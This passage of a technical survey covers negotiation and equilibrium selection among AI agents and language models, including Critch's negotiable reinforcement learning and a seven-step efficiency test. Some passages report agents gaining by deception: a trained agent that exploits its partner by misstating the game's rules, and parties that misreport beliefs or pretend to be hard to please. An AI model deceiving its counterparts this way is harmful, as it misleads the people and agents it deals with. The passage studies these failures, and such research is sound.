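In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) have each player submit a program that can read the other player's program. If the programs' initial choices clash, they can renegotiate and move to an outcome that is better for both players. Under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, every player prefers a program that can renegotiate, and the players are guaranteed a minimum payoff without having to agree in advance on a particular improvement. Renegotiation makes a clash less harmful, but it requires programs that can read and rely on each other's code, which companies may want to keep secret.

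*Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses a different cause of misplaced punishment. Agents trained to dislike inequality may penalise a fully cooperative partner just because its role earns more. The paper proposes measuring each agent's reward against its own possible range. In the meeting game, dividing each agent's return by its best possible return turns the egalitarian rule into the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. An owner can still prefer another rule.

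An agent could also find out how flexible its partner is before deciding whether to give way. The agents in *ConventionPlay* (2026) do this in games with a shared return. They follow the habits of partners that can't adapt, but keep signalling a better joint plan to partners that can. This persistence helps everyone in those games, but in the meeting game the same skill would let agent 1 identify a flexible partner and hold out for A.

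### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models can explain their preferences to unfamiliar partners, and they don't always do worse with them than with familiar ones. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models bought resources from a common pool for their private projects. Each model could send up to five messages before every purchase. If they tried to buy more than the pool contained, both got nothing. The table shows their joint reward as a percentage of the maximum. Under strong conflict, the best joint total was about half of what the two models could earn in total if each had the pool to itself.

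| Pair | Strong conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 68.2 | 94.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 with itself | 56.8 | 76.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 Mini | 79.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 | 74.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 85.1 |

Under strong conflict, every mixed pair did at least as well as two copies of its stronger member. The gain seems to come from avoiding clashes rather than finding better deals. Sonnet paired with GPT-5 Mini overdrew the pool in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Sonnet and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. But the mixed pair found the best joint allocation in 34.4% of rounds, compared with 38.4% for two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

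These results don't contradict those of Stastny and colleagues, because nobody had trained the models to follow different fairness rules. The models may even share a rule, since one of their common failures was to split resources equally when an unequal split would have earned more in total.

Wyse and colleagues mainly paired models with copies of themselves, but they also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models. Without contracts, Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to pay GPT-4.1 for help, while Qwen-3-30B kept only 6%. Qwen was just as unreliable with copies of itself, so the unfamiliar partner did not cause this. When a program enforced the trades, the joint reward stayed high even with Qwen. Enforcement works well against broken promises, but the partners still have to agree on terms.

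*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which agents faced unfamiliar partners in new situations. The tested agent sometimes played mostly with copies of itself and sometimes as the only newcomer to a group with its own habits. Some agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. The scoring divides strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, so it is better suited to measuring whether agents cooperate than how they settle a dispute between two fair outcomes.

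### When the parties expect different things

Parties can agree on a fairness rule and still disagree about what a policy will lead to. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties that negotiate the policy of a machine they will own together. They have different goals and different beliefs about the environment. Each knows what the other believes but does not want to change its own beliefs.

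If the parties can randomise between policies, every Pareto-efficient policy maximises a weighted sum

w_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 E_2[U_2]

for some weights that add up to 1. U_i is party i's utility, and E_i is the average that party i expects according to its own beliefs. If the parties share the same beliefs, the machine can keep the same weights throughout. If they don't, the weights have to change as the machine makes observations.

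Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. The robot will see the cake as either red or green. Suppose Alice thinks red has a probability of 0.9, Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.5, and their weights are equal. The weighted sum then has one part for each colour:

red: 0.5 × 0.9 × U_1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × U_2 = 0.45 U_1 + 0.25 U_2

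green: 0.5 × 0.1 × U_1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × U_2 = 0.05 U_1 + 0.25 U_2

The robot's choice of what to do with a red cake affects only the first line, so the robot can maximise each line separately. Dividing the numbers in the first line by their total, 0.70, gives Alice a new weight of about 0.64 and Bob 0.36. If the cake is green, Alice's weight is about 0.17 and Bob's is about 0.83.

In general, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of two competing theories in the same way, but here the more accurate party gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its predictions. If each party also considers successive observations independent, a second red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.76, and a third to 0.85.

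The shifting weights work like a bet. In Critch's original numbers, Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. They can agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27.

### What the weights leave open

Equal starting weights do not guarantee a deal that both parties would accept. When Bob gives red a probability of 0.5, the robot splits a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. Bob expects 25, but Alice expects only 18 and would rather split every cake. If the robot instead gave Alice all of a red cake one time in three, she would expect 21 and Bob 21.7, which is better for both than splitting every cake. The parties still have to bargain over such details.

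The bet also looks less attractive to an outsider, because giving one party the whole cake yields a total utility of 30, whatever the cake's colour, while splitting it always yields 40. The agreement is efficient only because each party judges it by its own beliefs, and they can't both be right. If Bob merely knows something that Alice doesn't, she should try to learn it instead of betting against him. Critch suggests she might offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for the information.

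The parties also have to report their beliefs honestly. In the published NIPS (2018) reviews of a later paper on the method, one reviewer argued that the parties have an interest in supplying accurate models, because the machine rewards good predictions. But a party can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob really gives red a probability of 0.1, but reports 0.5. The robot will then split a red cake instead of giving it all to Alice, and will still give Bob all of a green one. Bob's true expected return rises from 27 to 29, while Alice's falls from 27 to 18. Another reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought many would prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favoured the other side.

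### Whether the loser would stay

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the method on a grid with two goals. Party 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. Party 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would fail. Despite the paper's title, the agent planned with these two models instead of learning by trial and error.

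When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 and turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplied party 1's weight relative to party 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiplied it by about 6. In a run where moves could fail, the first move failed. Party 1 had considered failure impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing party expected to receive as the agent moved. Party 2 thought it had a good chance of success until the agent turned away from Party 2's goal, and then its estimate fell sharply. Party 1 thought it had no chance after the single failed move. The researchers warn that such parties may be tempted to stop cooperating.

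A party that accepts the policy at the start may want to leave it later, even if nobody has broken the agreement. Alice accepts the all-or-nothing bet because she expects 27, but once the robot sees a green cake, she is certain to get nothing. Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that the benefit depends on the parties' willingness to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. They leave the case where the parties keep some control over the machine to future work.

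If the parties can leave, they can still make a smaller bet. Suppose each can leave after seeing the colour and get 10. The robot could give the winner the whole cake half the time and split it otherwise. The winner would average 25 and the loser 10, which is just enough for the loser to stay. Before seeing the colour, each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which keeps half the gain from the full bet. In a longer task, the machine would have to compare each party's expected return with what it would get by leaving at every step, much as Murray and Gordon's planner checks whether an agent would gain by cheating.

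## Testing whether negotiation led to an efficient outcome

An agreement that no agent has an incentive to leave can still fall far short of the possible reward. In the public goods game, ten DCL agents agreed more than 99% of the time but missed 27% of the possible welfare. A designer therefore has to measure efficiency separately from agreement, and then test whether the negotiation caused any improvement.

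### A test in seven steps

Let V_i be agent i's average return under the agreed joint policy, V_i(π) its return under another joint policy π, and d_i its return when negotiation fails.

1. Find W*, the highest total return that any joint policy can produce. The share of the available gain that the agents captured is E = Σ_i (V_i − d_i) / (W* − Σ_i d_i).
2. Look for a joint policy that everyone would prefer. The slack, S = max_π min_i (V_i(π) − V_i), is the most that a different joint policy could add to every agent's return at once.
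3. Compute each agent's gain over disagreement, g_i = V_i − d_i, and report the lowest gain as well as the total.
4. Compute what each agent could gain by breaking the agreement while the others keep it: D_i = max V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i. The maximum runs over agent i's own policies π_i′, and the returns include any penalty.
5. Record the agreement rate (agreements divided by negotiations) and the breach rate (broken agreements divided by agreements).
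6. Give each agent unfamiliar partners, then partners that lie about their values or break their promises. If its return with them is U_i, report the loss V_i − U_i, and check whether U_i is below d_i.
7. Repeat the training from several random starting points, called seeds. Report the spread and the worst run along with the average.

In a small game with a known model, linear programming can find W* and S exactly. Maximising Σ_i w_i V_i(π) for many sets of weights w can trace the Pareto frontier. In a larger game, a central controller trained on the total reward may miss the best policy, so its result is only a lower bound on W*. An upper bound is the sum of each agent's best possible return if all the others helped it. In the meeting game, this bound is 3 + 2 = 5, while W* is 4.

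The share E is more informative than a percentage of the maximum because it counts only gains over the fallback. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of language models to divide items that the two valued differently. The models averaged 109.8 points per round, or 86% of the maximum of 127.5. Two agents that always claim everything get 82.5 each. With that greedy play as the fallback, the models captured only 27.3 of the 45 available points, so E is 61%.

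Estimates of d_i can also mislead. Agents that nearly always reach a deal get little practice at acting without one. If they play badly when talks fail, the estimate drops and the agreement looks better than it is. A designer should also compare V_i with the returns of agents that never learned to negotiate.

To estimate D_i, a designer can freeze the other agents and train a new one against them. The new agent may fail to find the best way to cheat, so a low estimate doesn't prove that the agreement is stable.

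A high agreement rate is a good sign only if a deal can benefit both sides. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), language models bargained over prices. In a third of the cases, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave someone worse off. GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a loss in 11.5% of these cases when the buyer was o3, compared with 2.3% on average across five buyers. Evaluations therefore need separate agreement rates for cases where a mutually beneficial deal exists and cases where none does.

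Averages can also hide failed training runs. Piche and colleagues report that 2 of their 8 seeds ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned 82.5 in the item game, the other six must have averaged about 119, or 93% of the maximum, and the overall average of 86% would describe neither group. Playing more games with the same trained agents measures each run's score more precisely, but not how often training fails.

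### A higher total with one loser

The following results are invented. Three robots share a warehouse and negotiate a joint policy.

| Agent | No deal, d_i | Deal, V_i | Gain, g_i | Gain from breaking the deal, D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | −3 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 10 | – |

Suppose the joint policy with the highest total return gives the agents 18, 15 and 10, so W* is 43. The agents gained 10 of the 13 available points, so E is 77%. The slack S is 1, because this policy would add 1 to each agent's negotiated return, and no policy could add more than 1 to all three without the total exceeding W*.

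Total welfare has risen by a third, but agent 3 is worse off than without a deal and would gain 4 by breaking it. Better training alone wouldn't solve this, since even the policy with the highest total welfare leaves agent 3 below its fallback of 12. A side payment of 4 from agent 1 to agent 3 would solve it, because the returns would then be 13, 14 and 13, and everyone would gain. The designer should also find out why agent 3 accepted the deal. It may have misjudged its own return, or another agent may have misled it.

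### Isolating the effect of negotiation

Negotiating agents often differ from the agents they are compared with in more than one way. Four comparisons help to separate the causes.

- The same agents without messages. They have to train again without the negotiation stage, because silencing trained negotiators would only show that they had come to rely on it. If the negotiators do better than this group, the learning algorithm alone can't explain their success.
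- The same agents with messages but no enforcement. If this group does as well as agents with binding agreements, enforcement isn't the cause of the gain.
- Binding agreements with random proposals. If the negotiators do better, the gain doesn't come only from having a chance to refuse bad plans.
- A central controller that maximises the total reward. If it reaches a high total and the negotiators don't, the game isn't simply too hard to learn.

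Random proposals can often lead to an efficient outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they produce the plan CC one time in four. If the agents accept only CC and get ten attempts before each move, they will agree on it 94% of the time without having learned anything about making proposals.

Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues' other game, shows why comparisons without enforcement and with a shared objective are useful. Two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values a coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both claim coins at the same time. If their claims total more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to their claims.

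Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning told each other their hands honestly, then both claimed all the coins. They averaged 27.5 points per round, exactly what they would have got without talking. Agents trained to maximise the total reward averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50, so the game was not too hard. But these cooperative agents got only 17.5 when they met greedy ones, which got 50.6.

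For comparison, Benac and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes a version without negotiation, in which each player chooses its promises alone. In the negotiated version, players take turns picking a partner and offering it a bundle of promises, which the partner accepts or refuses. The score is the sum of all players' gains, so a method could score well even if some players lost.

For small games, the researchers also work backwards from the last turn to compute how perfectly self-interested players would act under this protocol. If r_i* is the reward player i would get from acting this way and r_i is its actual reward, the error is Σ_i |r_i* − r_i|. Errors were largest when preferences were balanced, and they generally rose as more goals required a complete set of promises. The error measures how well a method plans, but not how efficient the outcome is, because an outcome that every player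 preferred to the computed one would still count as an error.

The benchmark can also include poison pills, which are promises that look attractive but help to complete a harmful goal later. In games with ten players, strongly opposed interests and mostly unwelcome goals, judging promises by their immediate value produced a gain of 5.7 without poison pills but a loss of 12.8 with them. The cautious rule, which assumes that good outcomes will happen anyway, still gained 11.6 with poison pills. In balanced games, a second learning method, which explores without rewards before it plans, did about as badly as PPO, scoring 44.7 points lower than no negotiation.

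GPT-5.2 converted the climate position papers into games for this benchmark, but no language model played them, so the results don't show how language models would negotiate.

### Choosing a good equilibrium without proposals

If the main problem is that agents settle on a bad equilibrium, a learning rule might steer them to a better one without any proposals. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) adapts rules that game theorists developed for one-shot games. Like Nash-Q, it uses the Q-values at each state as the payoffs.

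In one such rule, each agent has a private mood, either content or discontent.

1. A discontent agent picks an action at random. A content agent repeats its last action, apart from rare experiments.
2. A content agent stays content if nobody's action has changed. Otherwise, the agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r_i), where r_i is its payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is a small number.

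The probability that all n agents become content together is the product of these terms, ε^(n − Σ_i r_i), so it is highest for the joint action with the highest total payoff. If the agents in the meeting game divide their rewards by 3 and set ε to 0.01, both become content with probability 4.6% at AA, 1% at BB, and 0.01% when they miss each other. As ε shrinks, the agents spend nearly all their time at AA.

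Zhang and colleagues prove that the mood rule leads to the joint policy with the highest social welfare, whether or not that policy is an equilibrium. Another rule leads to the best deterministic equilibrium, if there is one. They tested the mood rule on a two-stage Stag Hunt, in which each hunter got 3.75 if both chose stag in both stages and 1 if both chose hares. Over 100 runs, the mood rule led the agents to choose stag. With log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time reconsiders and usually picks its best reply, they moved to hares.

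The guarantee holds only in the limit, as training time goes to infinity and ε goes to zero, and Zhang and colleagues don't establish how long learning takes. Each agent must observe everyone's actions and store a value for every joint action. Agents must also be able to affect one another's payoffs at every state, which probably wouldn't be true of robots at opposite ends of a warehouse.

### A single bit of feedback

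The agents in Kiremitci and colleagues' method need less information. They observe the state and their own rewards, but not one another's actions. Each agent repeatedly picks a whole policy at random, tries it for a few hundred steps and then sends one bit, 1 for content or 0 for discontent.

An agent sends 0 if it estimates that it could gain more than a set tolerance by changing its policy alone. Otherwise, it sends 1 with probability

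ξ^(C_i − V_i(π)),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that all the agents share and C_i is at least as high as any return agent i can get. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the agents endorse a joint policy unanimously with probability ξ^(ΣC_i − ΣV_i(π)) if it is an equilibrium within their tolerances, and never otherwise. The best equilibrium therefore collects the most endorsements. Each agent counts how often its own policies were part of a unanimous endorsement, and finally commits to the one with the highest count.

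In the meeting game with ξ = 0.25, C_1 = 3 and C_2 = 2, the agents unanimously endorse AA in 25% of trials and BB in 6.25%, so they settle on AA. If the agents use the logarithms of their returns, the rule favours the highest product of returns instead of the highest sum. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with a tolerance (D_i in the test) of 0 can endorse only DD, but agents with a tolerance above 1 can endorse CC and pass up the gain from defecting.

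Kiremitci and colleagues bound the expected regret R_T, the welfare lost over T steps compared with always following the best equilibrium:

expected R_T ≤ k_1 + k_2 log T + k_3 e T

The k's are constants, and e is how often agents act at random while they try out a policy. The regret is logarithmic apart from the last term, which grows in proportion to T unless e is zero. This term arises because agents judge each policy while their partners sometimes act at random, so they may pick one that is slightly worse in normal play. The proof also requires a single best equilibrium and sufficiently accurate estimates of the returns.

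Negotiation in the experiments required little communication but a lot of experience. Three agents with three actions in each of three states had 19,683 joint policies to choose from, and their welfare came close to the optimum after about a million trials of at least 200 steps each. That is at least 200 million steps in the environment, but less than a megabyte of communication, even if each agent sent its bit separately to the other two. A fourth state would raise the number of joint policies to 531,441.

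An agent can also gain by pretending to be hard to please. If agent 2 secretly sets ξ to 0.25³ instead of 0.25, it becomes content with AA in only 1.6% of trials, and the unanimous endorsement rate for AA falls to the same level. The rate for BB stays at 6.25%, so the agents settle on BB. The mood rule has a similar weakness. In both methods, the designer's welfare formula still determines whose interests count for more.

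### Learning how the other agent learns

Learning-aware agents don't need a common welfare formula. They pursue their own reward, but take into account that their actions affect what other agents learn. Meulemans and colleagues let such an agent play a long series of games while its partner keeps updating its policy. The partner learns from a batch of B parallel games at a time, so an action in one of them can affect all later games. The algorithm, COALA-PG, credits the action with

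(1/B) × (remaining reward in this game + reward in all later games across the batch)

The agent doesn't have to know its partner's policy or learning rule, unlike a LOLA agent, which calculates its partner's next update. Against ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, learning-aware agents found strategies that made the partner cooperate more than the agents themselves did. When two agents with such strategies met, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

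The agents cooperated only if they trained with a mixture of ordinary learners and learning-aware ones. Groups of only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection because no agent could observe how the others responded to its behaviour. In a two-player version of Cleanup, mixed training also led to higher rewards and a fairer division of the cleaning. These experimental results don't guarantee that the agents reach an efficient equilibrium in other games.

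*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cooperation without a special learning rule. The agents played half of their 100-round games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. They weren't told which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out during the game and adapt. An agent that adapts gives its partner a reason to influence it, and mutual influence again led to cooperation. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

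Piche and colleagues used a related method, Advantage Alignment, to train language models. An action's advantage, A, is the amount by which its return exceeds the average. Agent 1 reinforces its action at step t in proportion to

A_1(t) + βγ A_2(t) Σ_k<t γ^(t−k) A_1(k),

where β sets the strength of the second part. With β = 1 and γ close to 1, suppose an action costs agent 1 half a point and gives agent 2 one point. If agent 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the agent learns to take the helpful action. If they add up to −2, the total is −2.5 and it learns to withhold help. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

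| Method | Must know while learning | Must communicate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood rule, state by state | Everyone's actions, own value for each joint action | Nothing | Highest welfare in the limit |
| One-bit feedback | State, own rewards, shared ξ | One bit per agent per trial | Near-logarithmic regret against the best equilibrium |
| COALA-PG | Many games with partners that are still learning | Nothing | Cooperation in two-player tests, no guarantee |
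| Advantage Alignment | Partners' advantages | Nothing during play beyond the game's own messages | Cooperation in most runs, no guarantee |

Agents can therefore sometimes reach good outcomes without proposals. But the methods with guarantees depend on every agent following the same rule, and the learning-aware methods depend on training with suitable partners. Proposals can let two agents that have just met agree on terms before they act, which none of the four methods allows.

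### Language models trained to negotiate

Advantage Alignment raised the average in Trust-and-Split from 27.5 to 41.6 points, an increase equal to 63% of the available gain. The trained models also did better against greedy partners than unconditional cooperators did, getting 26.2 points compared with 17.5. But they took advantage of unconditional cooperators, getting 44.9 points while the cooperators got 37.1.

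Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit fixed ones, a direct test of D_i. Against GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, the new agent learned to profit by misstating the rules. In some games, it claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and its partner accepted this. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate instead. The method succeeded only with models from the Qwen 2.5 family. All three runs with the same settings on an Olmo 3 model broke down.

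Most other recent training studies are about negotiating prices. Any deal between the seller's minimum s and the buyer's maximum b is efficient, and the price p only divides the gain, with the seller getting a share of (p − s)/(b − s). Bergemann and colleagues record binding offers separately from messages, so a program can compute such measures without interpreting the conversation. In their tournament of five models from 2025, o3 got the largest share in both roles and also closed the most deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it closed the fewest deals and also got the smallest share.

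Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models. Training them to imitate another model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gain but lowered the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but reduced their share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensible refusals from irrational acceptances.

A larger share for one side is weak evidence that the outcome was efficient. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters captured more than twice the share of the gain that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller that learned both to bargain harder and to find buyers who valued the item more. Only finding such buyers can raise the total gain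 from a sale, so an evaluation should report its effect separately from that of harder bargaining.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) studies negotiation over more than prices. Two copies of a model with conflicting personas discuss a problem until they agree on one concrete solution, and they get no reward during training if they fail. This encourages agreement, but it may also teach an agent to accept a solution it should refuse. Testing the agents on problems where no solution is acceptable to both sides would show whether they can still refuse.
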